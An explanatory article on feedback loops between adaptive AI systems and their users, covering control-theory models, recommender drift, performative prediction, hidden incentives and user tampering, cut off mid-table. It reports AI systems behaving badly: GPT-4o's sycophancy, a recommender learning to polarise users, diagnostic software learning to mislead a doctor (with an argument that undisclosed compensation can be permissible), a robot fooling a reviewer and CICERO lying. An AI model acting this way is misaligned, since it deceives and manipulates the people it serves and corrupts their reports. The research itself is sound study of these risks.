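# Feedback loops between adaptive AI systems and their users, and the constraints that can be placed on them

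## What is a feedback loop between an AI system and its user?

A feedback loop between an AI system and its user is a cycle in which the system's output affects the user, and the user's response affects the system's next output. Such loops arise with any adaptive system, which is one that changes its behaviour towards a user based on what it has sensed of that user or of others. Video feeds are the most familiar example, but chatbots that remember earlier conversations, AI companions and games that read a player's heart rate also form these loops. The terms used to describe them come from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with self-correcting devices such as thermostats and autopilots. The loops raise moral and legal questions because they can change a person considerably through small steps, none of which would attract attention on its own.

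A short-video feed is a recommender system, which selects and orders items for a user, and it needs some sign of what the user likes. According to *Beyond a Scalar* (2026), watch time has become the main engagement feedback on short-video platforms because they can log it for nearly every video they show. In the production system behind *RECAP* (2026), a method for building user profiles from viewing histories, a view counts as effective if it lasts more than 7 seconds or reaches the end of the video, and any other view counts as a negative response. Watch time is a proxy signal, a measurable response that stands in for what the user wants or needs.

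Suppose someone stays for twenty seconds on a video about baking bread. The system raises its estimate of this person's interest in baking and puts more baking videos in the feed. The person watches some of them, and the system measures their interest again. By then the person is slightly different, having seen several baking videos that would not otherwise have come up, and may like baking more as a result or be tired of it.

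Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, measured how strongly TikTok's feed reacts to such signals. Their automated accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the feed, watching every video on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. Cooking videos came to make up 44.5% of the feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5% and 1.5%. Because the accounts followed a script, the experiment shows only how the system adapts to the user, not how the user adapts to the system. People's tastes do change, and Herder and Atzenbeck, in *Feedback loops and mutual reinforcement in personalized interaction*, point out that users also learn how a personalised system behaves and adjust their expectations to it, which may change their daily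 activities and decisions in the long term.

### The parts of a loop

Control theory divides a feedback loop into four parts. The controller selects an action, the actuator carries it out, the process is what the loop regulates, and the sensor measures the state of the process and sends the measurement back to the controller. In a heated room, the thermostat is the controller, the heater is the actuator, the room's temperature is the process, and a built-in thermometer is the sensor.

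Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, carried this scheme over to AI systems. In their model, DECAI (short for Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems), the AI is the controller and the user is the process. The interface takes both remaining roles, since it presents the output and also collects the response. The scheme fits quite different products:

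| Part | Video feed | Chatbot with memory | Game that reads heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Recommender system | Language model plus stored notes on the user | Rules that set the difficulty |
| Actuator | Screen that plays the next video | Chat window | Tempo of the music, strictness of the scoring |
| Process | Viewer | Person in the conversation | Player |
| Sensor | Log of watch time, likes and skips | Message box, rating buttons | Wrist sensor, camera |

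Calling a person a process may seem odd. Ibrahim and colleagues soften the analogy by treating the AI and the user as working together towards an objective, which they propose should be to minimise harm to the user. That is a sensible objective for an assessor to judge a system against, but De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) note in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that most recommender systems optimise primarily for engagement.

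The DECAI update rule is

O(t+1) = f_AI( O(t), α · I_sensed(t) )

where O(t) is the AI's output at time t, I_sensed(t) is the user input that reaches the AI, f_AI is whatever the system does to turn one into the other, and α is a coefficient that determines how much the input affects the next output. At the very start, before there is any response to sense, the system works from preferences that the user enters, from third-party data such as cookies, or from a default.

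The word "sensed" in the rule is important because the interface affects what each side receives. The user sees the AI's output as the interface presents it, and the AI receives only as much of the user's reaction as the interface lets through. Ibrahim and colleagues describe design features by whether they demand, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action. Their example is TikTok's "not interested" button, which is in the share menu or behind a long press. This design discourages people from signalling dislike, while autoplay lets them signal interest by doing nothing. A viewer who watches an upsetting video with distaste may therefore supply the same data as one who enjoys it. On this account, two products with the same algorithm but different buttons have different feedback loops.

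The rule covers only the AI's half of the cycle. De Pasquale and colleagues also model the user's half. The user has an internal state, and the next state depends on the current one and on the recommendation. The user's actions, such as watching, buying or skipping, also depend on both. With both halves specified, one can calculate how the loop will develop.

### Reinforcing and balancing loops

A balancing loop reduces deviations from a set target. A thermostat, the standard example, turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. A reinforcing loop increases deviations from the starting point. For example, a user with a little interest in baking is shown more baking videos, which increase that interest. Control engineers call these negative and positive feedback, respectively, where "positive" means only that a change causes more change in the same direction.

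Systems that adapt to bodily signals are mostly balancing loops by design. Researchers call them biocybernetic loops, and *How Can Mixed Reality Benefit From Physiologically-Adaptive Systems?* (Chiossi and Mayer, 2023) traces the idea to work by Pope and colleagues. The system measures and processes a signal such as heart rate, skin conductance or brain activity, and changes its own behaviour in response. The change is meant to move the user towards a target state, such as being attentive but not overloaded.

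*Emotion- and Performance-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop in a dance game that adjusts its difficulty to the player. A camera follows the player's movements and face while a wrist sensor measures heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats. Software converts the emotional signals into a score from −1 to +1, classes the score as negative, neutral or positive, and grades the dancing on five levels. A fixed table covering the fifteen combinations of emotion and performance determines how the difficulty changes. Poor dancing with negative emotion lowers it, excellent dancing with positive emotion raises it, and many of the combinations in between leave it unchanged. The designers set the gain, which is how strongly the system's next output responds to a given change in what it senses, at 0.03. They also capped each adjustment and required a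 wait between adjustments so that the difficulty would not swing back and forth.

In a trial where 20 people each played one 15-minute session, players of the adaptive version performed 82.5% of movements correctly, compared with 74.8% for players at a fixed difficulty, and all of them finished the session. Zhao and colleagues concede that the comparison cannot show whether reading emotions added anything to reading performance. The trial was also too short to show how such a loop affects someone over months.

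The same kind of measurement can drive a feedback loop in either direction. *Physiologically Driven Storytelling* (Frey, Ostrin and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for stories that change with the reader's breathing, skin conductance and eye movements. One suggested use is a plot that becomes more intense as the reader gets scared, which is a reinforcing loop. The paper also cites a horror game that uses heart rate for the opposite purpose, to encourage the player to remain calm. A user may be unable to tell which kind of loop they are in, which is one reason why Chiossi and Mayer want designers to disclose which state the system is optimising for and to let people return to a neutral state.

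Designers can make a loop more or less reactive without changing its target or sensors. *Evaluation of an Adaptive Game that Uses EEG Measures* reports an experiment with a version of Tetris driven by brain signals, which compared two systems with the same target and sensors. The conservative system changed the speed of the falling blocks only when the signals deviated from baseline by more than 200%, while the liberal one reacted at 100%.

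### Three speeds of adaptation

The fastest adaptation happens within a session. Each chatbot reply depends on the conversation so far, so the tone and assumptions in a user's message become part of the input for the next answer. The dance game takes about an eighth of a second to go from sensing to adaptation, although the waiting period makes actual changes less frequent. This kind of adaptation doesn't have to last beyond the session.

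A stored profile can create a feedback loop that runs over weeks or years. ChatGPT's first memory feature, in April 2024, saved notes during a conversation, usually on a strong cue such as "remember that". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of the 2026 version, a background process now builds a profile of the user from many past conversations, without needing to be asked. Users can read and correct a summary of it. The profile shapes later answers, which prompt further conversations for the process to draw on. Feeds also keep profiles. In *RECAP*, the system updates its description of a viewer in batches of up to 50 watched videos, starting from the previous description, so an early misreading may influence later ones.

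The third speed is retraining, in which responses from many users change the model itself. For language models this has mostly been slow. According to Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, most providers released a new model only every few months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a Cursor coding model that learns from users' responses by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training process adjusts it towards those that earn a higher score. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. Recommender systems can be faster still. In Yandex Music's system, described in the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), new model weights reach the live service every 10 minutes, and the median delay between a listening event and an updated model is 45 minutes.

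Material from the second loop can pass into the third, because OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. Closing a conversation ends only the first loop.

### A worked example

The simplest model of a loop needs one number for the user and one for the feed. Let x(t) be a user's extra interest in some topic at round t, over and above the usual level, and let u(t) be the extra exposure that the feed provides. Then

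x(t+1) = a · x(t) + b · u(t)

Here a is the share of extra interest that survives from one round to the next without help, and b is the amount that each unit of extra exposure adds. The feed sets exposure in proportion to interest, u(t) = g · x(t), where g is the gain. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x(t+1) = (a + b·g) · x(t)

so that each round multiplies interest by the same factor, a + b·g. Take a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and a starting interest of 1. With a gain of 1 the feed supplies one unit of exposure in the first round, and interest becomes 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. In the second round it becomes 1.21. With a gain of 0.5 the factor is 0.95 and interest declines.

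| Gain g | Factor per round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no response by the feed) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.59 | 6.73 |

The rows differ only in how strongly the feed responds to the user. The factor reaches 1 at a gain of (1 − 0.8)/0.3, or about 0.67. Interest fades when the gain is below that value and grows without any further cause when it is above. The feed can have a large effect even when interest fades. In the middle row, where the gain is 0.5, interest falls to 0.36 after 20 rounds, but without the feed's response it would have fallen to 0.01. Nearly all of the remaining interest is therefore an induced shift, a change that would not have happened without the system's behaviour.

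A negative gain turns the model into a balancing loop with zero extra interest as its target. At g = −1 the factor is 0.5 and the interest soon vanishes. But a balancing loop can respond too strongly. At g = −7 the factor is −1.3, and interest swings from one side of the target to the other, landing further away each time. The caps and the waiting period in the dance game guard against this kind of overreaction.

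The model leaves out limits on growth. A user's interest in baking cannot grow by 10% a round forever, because baking can fill at most 100% of the feed and the user has limited time. De Pasquale and colleagues use a model with such limits built in. A user's opinion lies between 0 and 1, and the feed recommends content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. In each round, the opinion moves a fraction α of the way towards the recommendation. If α is 0.1, a user who starts at 0.55 reaches about 0.95 after 20 rounds, while one who starts at 0.45 falls to about 0.05. Opinions therefore level off only at the extremes. Both models also leave out boredom, friends, other media and the possibility that people engage most with what enrages them, which De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge.

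The threshold also appears in more complex models. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) studies users who influence one another on several topics, and finds that the loop can become unstable when the designer rewards engagement excessively. In a later extension, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), the gain is the solution to an optimisation problem. These are mathematical results, not measurements of a platform. A commercial feed is unlikely to have a setting labelled g. The gain results from what the training rewards and how the ranking uses it, and outsiders have to estimate it by experiment.

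### Constraining a loop and constraining an output

Most content rules apply to individual outputs. For example, a moderation filter allows or blocks a video or a reply. A normative constraint on a feedback loop is a moral, legal or design rule that limits how outputs may depend on the user's responses, or that limits the trajectory. The trajectory is the whole sequence of outputs, responses and user states over time.

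Suppose that the gain in the worked example is 1 and a regulator forbids the feed to supply more than 2 units of extra exposure in any round. Interest still climbs even though every output complies. It settles near 3, three times its starting level, and stays there for as long as the feed keeps running at the limit. If a rule instead holds the gain below 0.67, interest returns to its usual level, although the rule sets no limit on exposure in any given round.

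Real cases have the same structure. One workout video is ordinary in a feed, but the fitness account in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues received 76 of them in 200 videos, against 3 for the comparison account. Whether that is too many depends on who is watching (a person recovering from an eating disorder is in a different position from an amateur runner) and how long it continues, so no one could tell by inspecting a single video.

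De Pasquale and colleagues argue that correcting an unfair disparity at a single point in time may fail in a closed loop, because the mechanism that produced the disparity continues to operate and can bring it back. They prefer to make fairness over time one of the aims the system optimises, rather than a hard requirement at every step. That preference is open to dispute where the harm should never be traded against engagement.

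Some evidence from practice suggests that checks on separate parts can miss what a loop does. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or praise users beyond what the facts supported. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. The following month it added that several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial but may have tipped the model into sycophancy in combination. This is the company's own early and tentative assessment. But a thumbs-up rates only one reply, and a user can sincerely approve of every reply in a conversation that does them no good as a whole.

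## How does the loop change both the user and the data?

The worked example in the previous section showed a feedback loop changing the user's interest. The loop also changes the data, because the log fills with responses to items that the system selected. Both effects can arise without anyone intending them, whether the system optimises for watch time, accurate predictions or correct diagnoses.

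### Exposure that changes interest

Jiang and colleagues modeled this process formally in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). At each step, the recommender picks a few items to show, the user clicks or doesn't click depending on their current interest in each one, and the recommender updates on the clicks. The user's interest at the next step may depend on their current interest, the items they saw and their clicks. The loop is degenerate if interest moves arbitrarily far from its starting point. In the weak form, interest can still return towards that point along the way, while in the strong form it eventually stays beyond any given distance.

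In the simplest version, each round multiplies the user's interest in an item, μ, by a fixed factor 1 + k, much as in the earlier worked example. Interest drifts without bound if k is above 0 or below −2, and settles if k is between −2 and 0. When k is above 0, a negative starting value grows in the same way as a positive one, so a mild dislike can become a strong one.

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris and colleagues describe a user who has some preference for objectionable videos. The system may end up showing this person mostly such videos, and the person may end up seeking them out. The paper calls the narrowing of what people see a "filter bubble" and the progressive reinforcement of their own views an "echo chamber". A more varied feed would undo the filter bubble, but it might do little about the echo chamber once a person's interests have changed.

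Jiang and colleagues also looked at ways of slowing the drift, such as making the model less accurate, adding random recommendations and letting the pool of candidate items grow. Interest is a hidden variable in their model, and this limitation affects everything below. A platform records clicks and has to infer μ from them, so it cannot look up k in its logs.

### Data that record the system's own choices

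A feed that never shows someone woodworking videos collects no evidence about whether that person would like them. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives similar examples outside entertainment. Hiring software has performance data only on people the employer hired, a lender has repayment data only on people who received a loan, and predictive policing software records crime only where the police patrol. The missing cases are not a random selection, so collecting more data in the same way does not fill the gap.

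One classification of feedback loops treats a decision system as a pipeline. A person with certain characteristics enters, the system measures some features, a trained model makes a prediction, a decision follows, and eventually an outcome appears. The decision can feed back into any of several stages, and each loop is named after the stage it changes.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
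|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | The person's actual characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | The measured characteristics | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| ML model | The data that train the model | A hiring system learns only about the candidates it selected |
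| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A lender expects default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |

Several of these loops usually run at once. A video feed can change a viewer's taste, the viewing history that stands in for that taste, the training data and the set of people who keep using the app. Sampling and model loops can make the data unrepresentative, while feature and outcome loops can make a measurement diverge from what it is supposed to measure. An individual loop is harder to detect because the data may still describe the person accurately after the system has changed them.

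Feedback can also correct errors. In one of the simulations by Pagan and colleagues, a recommender initially underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the group's clicks gradually removed the error. But the simulation held users' interests fixed. When recommendations could change those interests, the same kind of system drove them towards opposite extremes, as in the opinion model of De Pasquale and colleagues.

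Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial when people respond strategically to the decision rule. A college applicant can study to become better qualified, which is an individual loop, or learn only how to score well on the admissions test, which is a feature loop. Users of a feed can also respond strategically, for example by skipping a video they would have enjoyed because they do not want twenty more like it.

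### Impulses read as wishes

Skipping an enjoyable video makes sense if the algorithm treats time spent as a sign of what a person wants. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, worked out how much of a burden it is for users to steer an algorithm this way. The model uses two terms from psychology to divide the user into a deliberate "system 2", which decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive "system 1", which determines how long the engagement lasts. The algorithm tries to maximise total engagement. One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but listens for longer to a favourite singer, whose songs are absorbing and distracting.

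This listener can correct the algorithm by refusing the singer's songs, at the price of some enjoyment now. Suppose that calm music is worth 10 to them per round and the singer's songs 9, and that a single refusal reveals what they want. Accepting the singer for T rounds yields 9T. Refusing once and hearing calm music from then on yields 10(T − 1), which is larger only if T exceeds 10. In general the user must look ahead by more than

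r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

rounds, where r(b) is the reward from the item they would choose on reflection and r(a) the reward from the tempting one. Shirali calls this minimum horizon the burden of alignment. Users who look less far ahead do better, by their own short-sighted reckoning, to go on accepting, and so the algorithm aligns them with its objective instead. The burden is heaviest when the tempting item is almost as good as the preferred one. The loss per round is then small, but it recurs for as long as the person uses the service.

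The threshold applies when other users' behaviour pushes the algorithm strongly towards the tempting item. If enough people share the listener's taste, they can steer the algorithm even without much foresight.

A signal that takes a little effort to send lowers the burden. Suppose the singer's songs hold the listener twice as long as calm music does, and the app has a button for showing disinterest that reduces the listener's payoff by 1 when pressed. The listener can now press the button and still accept the singer about half the time. The first round yields 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, later rounds yield 10 each, and the horizon falls from 10 rounds to 6.5. The button helps because people can signal disinterest without giving up the content. In this example, the advantage disappears once pressing the button reduces the payoff by 4.5, so it matters how easy the button is to reach.

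These figures illustrate the structure of the problem and are not estimates for any real service. Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows the users' strategies and responds to them as well as possible. A real system may give the button little weight, and a real user may not know how many refusals it takes.

Past behaviour creates a further problem even for someone with perfectly consistent preferences. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, proposed a measure called barrier-to-exit, the effort a user must make before a recommender detects that their preferences have changed. They had in mind people going through a divorce, a career change or a gender transition, whose logs no longer reflect who they are. Building each update of a profile on the previous version, as *RECAP* does, could plausibly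 raise this barrier.

### Assistants that compensate for their users

A personalised system can also learn to work around its user. Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, consider an adaptive assistant scored on an external measure of how well it and its user perform together. In their example, diagnostic software is rewarded when the patient's final diagnosis is accurate, but the doctor enjoys performing unusual surgery and so tends to judge patients sicker than they are.

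Suppose a patient's condition has a severity of 7 out of 10 and this doctor habitually adds 2 to whatever the software reports. A truthful report of 7 leads the doctor to a judgement of 9, while a report of 5 leads to the correct judgement. Reinforcement learning favours reporting 5 because it earns more reward, so the software can learn to mislead without anyone programming it to. Swaminathan and Danks show more generally that the best policy for an ideal partner is no longer best if the human's actual behaviour makes some other action score better.

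The software could instead try to learn the doctor's own goal and serve that. Compensation would then be unnecessary, but in this case the patient would be worse off. Swaminathan and Danks doubt that learning the goal would remove the problem, because inferences about a person's values are partial and noisy.

Compensation can escalate. A doctor who finds too few interesting cases may start adding 3, after which the software does best by reporting 4. The final diagnoses stay accurate, so checking them reveals no problem, but a reported severity of 4 no longer means what it did at the start. If the doctor discovers the adjustment, they may stop trusting the software even when it is right.

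Swaminathan and Danks hold that compensation is permissible, even when undisclosed, if there is good evidence that the user's values harm someone, if those affected would reasonably consent, and if the external goal is achievable and carries significantly more moral weight than the user's. The system must also compensate no more than necessary and actively limit the side effects. The consent condition is awkward because asking for consent may undo the benefit.

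The paper's empirical evidence is weaker than its argument. It cites a simulated robot that hovered its hand in front of a ball so that a human reviewer would see a successful grasp, and CICERO, a program that lied to its allies in the board game Diplomacy. Both systems gained from people's mistaken beliefs, but neither was an assistant that learned one person's habits and adjusted for them, so these cases don't show how often deployed assistants do this.

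### Models that change what they predict

A navigation app that identifies the fastest route can send so many drivers down it that the route becomes slow. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the theory, deploying a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ), and the model is judged by its error on D(θ).

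This leads to two ideas of a good model. A stable point is a model that has the lowest possible error on the data it gives rise to, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal point is a model whose error on the data it gives rise to is at least as low as any other model's error on the data that other model would give rise to. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that an optimal point is harder to find and certify because checking optimality requires knowing how people would have responded to every alternative, whereas checking stability requires only one model and its data.

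Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a video feed. Suppose a model predicts how likely a viewer is to finish a baking video, and the feed gives videos with higher predictions a better position. When the prediction is 50%, the viewer finishes 70% of these videos, and each 10-point increase in the prediction raises the actual rate by 2 points. A model trained on the initial data predicts 70%. Deploying it raises the actual rate to 74%, so the next model predicts 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%. The predictions eventually settle at 75%, with each retraining closing four-fifths of the remaining gap.

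| Model | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trained model | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal point | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's prediction is off by more than 6 points, yet the model still has the lowest error. Part of its advantage comes from pushing the viewer closer to always finishing, which makes the viewer easier to predict. Ordinary retraining does not find this model because each round treats the latest data as fixed.

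Retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β

In this condition, ε limits how far the distribution of data moves for a given change in the model. γ is the least amount by which the error function curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the function's slope changes as the model or the data change. In other words, people's response to the model must be weak relative to how clearly the data single out one best model. If any of these requirements fails, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is always 0 when the prediction is at least one half and always 1 when it is lower. The retrained models then alternate between predicting 1 and predicting 0 forever.

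Convergence does not guarantee a good result. Under somewhat different assumptions, Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points are close together when ε is small. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where a stable point is arbitrarily worse than the optimum. In other cases it constructs, methods for finding stable points converge to the model with the highest error on the data that results from its own deployment.

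*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, July 2026) reached a more optimistic result after dropping the requirement that the model's influence be weak. In Hardt's example, the time a visitor spends on a video is the sum of one part that reflects the video's quality and another proportional to the platform's own prediction. If training includes a large enough penalty on high predictions, repeated retraining converges however strong the influence is. The resulting predictions rank videos in order of quality, although the absolute numbers differ. Hardt also describes a click that depends 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality, and retraining still eventually settles on quality. Without a penalty, this would be slow, with 35% of the initial error remaining after 10 retrainings and 12% after 20.

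The result depends on some component that the model does not affect. That is plausible for a video's quality but less so for a person's interest, which changes with every exposure in the model of Jiang and colleagues. The two papers reach different conclusions largely because they hold different things fixed. The original theory of performative prediction has a similar gap. It assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times, which is not true of people, because they have memories. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend on every model deployed so far, as they might on a music platform. In that paper, a whole sequence of models is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower error on the data that arose.

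### What behaviour no longer shows

At the stable point in the example, the model predicts that the viewer will finish 75% of baking videos, and the viewer does. A second viewer might finish 75% whatever the model predicted. Both would leave the same kind of log, and the model would be equally accurate about both. But the first viewer's rate includes an induced shift of 5 points from the 70% baseline, while the second viewer's includes none. High accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether a system learned what someone wanted or led them to want what it showed.

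Testing before deployment does not solve this, because the system has not yet influenced its users. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper on people who take advice from an AI, describes a safety check that is never triggered and compares it to evaluating a predictor on data from before its release. The paper also cites a 2018 finding by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt that training on data from users already exposed to recommendations makes their behaviour more alike without making the recommendations more useful to them.

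Some of the lost information can be recovered before the loop settles. Hardt shows that two consecutive retrainings can reveal how strong the influence is. For the first viewer, the prediction rose from 70% to 74% and then to 74.8%, in steps of 4 and 0.8 points. The ratio of the second step to the first, 0.2, is the strength of the influence, and it can be used to calculate the original 70%. The second viewer's prediction would have gone straight to 75% and stayed there. Once the loop has settled, there are no more steps to compare.

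The calculation also requires that nothing else changed in the meantime. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, point out that real data usually shift both because of the model and because the world changes for other reasons. A viewer may finish more baking videos because of the feed, because winter has come or because a friend has opened a bakery. Hardt confirms that when the underlying signal or the strength of the influence varies over time, the ratio of successive steps no longer isolates the influence without further assumptions about how they vary.

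Hardt's main result, that the loop preserves the order of a person's preferences, holds when the influence is equally strong for every item. Unequal influence can change the order. Hardt's formula for this case divides each item's independent appeal by one minus the strength of the influence on it. A video with 3 minutes of independent appeal and an influence of 0.5 then settles at 6 minutes of watch time, while one with 4 minutes and an influence of 0.2 settles at 5. People watch the less appealing video longer because they are more suggestible about it. A penalty on high predictions can restore the right order in this example, but the watch times alone wouldn't show that it needed correcting.

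Finding out what someone wanted before they used an adaptive feed therefore requires evidence from outside the loop, such as answers they gave beforehand or the behaviour of similar people whose feeds did not adapt to them. Both are hard to get for someone who has used personalised feeds since childhood, because no earlier record of their adult tastes exists and most comparable people have used similar feeds.

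## Why would a system learn to influence its users when nobody asked it to?

In the model of Jiang and colleagues, a user's interests drifted as a side effect of seeing what the recommender selected. Under some kinds of training, the drift also raises the system's score, so training reinforces whatever behaviour produces it. This can happen when the score includes the user's later responses and the system's current outputs can change the user in ways that make those responses more favourable. The system can then learn to influence users even if its designers never made that a goal, because the score counts clicks regardless of why the user clicked.

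Suppose a feed shows one item a day. A user has a 50% chance of clicking a baking video and a 30% chance of clicking an angry political clip. But the first political clip draws the user into a dispute, which raises the chance of clicking later ones to 80%. A system that maximises the next click shows baking, but one that maximises clicks over two days shows political clips on both days, because the expected total is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 clicks instead of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.

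| What the feed shows | Clicks on day 1 | Clicks on each later day | Total over 2 days | Total over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking every day | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 15.0 |
| Political clips every day | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 23.5 |

Over a longer horizon, a smaller change in the user is enough to make up for the clicks lost on the first day. If the first clip raised the chance of a click only to 55%, two days of political clips would bring 0.85 clicks, fewer than baking's 1. Thirty days would bring 16.25, more than baking's 15.

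In reinforcement learning, designers usually set the horizon with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The system maximises

r(1) + γ · r(2) + γ² · r(3) + …

where r(t) is the reward at step t. With γ = 0 only the next response counts, and researchers call such training myopic. In the table's example, political clips cost 0.2 clicks on the first day and gain 0.3 on each later day. If the feed runs indefinitely, they pay off when 0.3γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 0.2, which means when γ is above 0.4.

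### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether myopic training, an apparently simple fix, removes the incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change that a system causes in its own input data. A recommender can cause one by changing what its users like or who its users are. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers, and the readers who stay may be easier to predict. Such shifts can also be desirable, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by helping drivers avoid crashes.

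Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist. In the example above, the incentive to show political clips is present for every feed but hidden from the one that maximises the next click. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the performance measure stays the same.

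One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. By cooperating, the agent loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5, but an agent trained only on the current round should still defect. Krueger and colleagues count defection as a pass because it shows that the agent is not giving up points now to gain more later.

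Ordinary myopic learners passed the test. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and at intervals replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner still trained only on the current round, but the populations often failed the test by ending up cooperating. The outer loop compared learners by their reward in the last round of each interval. Habitual cooperators scored higher in that round than habitual defectors because they had cooperated in the round before, so the outer loop copied them. Failures were more common in larger populations and with more frequent selection.

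A myopic learner could also fail without any outer loop. With γ = 0, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it credited its current cooperation with points that its earlier cooperation had earned.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. Adding the outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60%. Since the researchers had built the drift into the simulation, the result shows that selection can increase drift, but not how much occurs on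 a real service.

One proposed remedy, context swapping, repeatedly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that the benefit of any investment it makes goes to another learner. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a causal diagram to locate a recommender's incentive to influence its users. It starts with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked the same three articles on student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Alice is therefore more likely to click an article on federal politics, even though their logs are identical. To represent this difference, the diagram needs a variable for users' opinions and interests,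 which the system doesn't observe.

With this variable included, a recommendation can affect the reward by two routes:

recommendation → recorded response → reward

recommendation → user's opinions → later recorded response → reward

Designers want the system to use the first route. The second gives it an incentive to influence opinions if doing so raises later engagement. The system does not need to represent anyone's opinions to use this route, because training can link early recommendations to later clicks without modeling what happened in between.

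Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender on five simulated users to see whether a standard algorithm would find the second route. Each user received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. The simulation made users more partisan when they were exposed to the opposing side, based on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues on social media.

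The recommender tested left-wing users' responses to left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked but which made them more partisan. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users. For the centrist user, whom it could not usefully polarise, it followed existing tastes. It used the same strategy with users it had not been trained on.

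A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever had done best. In this simulation, giving up deliberate polarisation would therefore have reduced engagement only slightly, yet repeated training runs converged on that strategy. The experiment depends on a simplified polarisation effect that the researchers supplied. It shows that a common algorithm can discover such an effect and use it, but not that any platform's algorithm has done so.

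### Chatbots trained on users' approval

A language model can influence someone in more ways than a system that chooses between three news sources. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. The same model simulated the users' ratings of replies, from 1 to 10, except in the setting about risky actions, which used GPT-4o-mini. Each round of training used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

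| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
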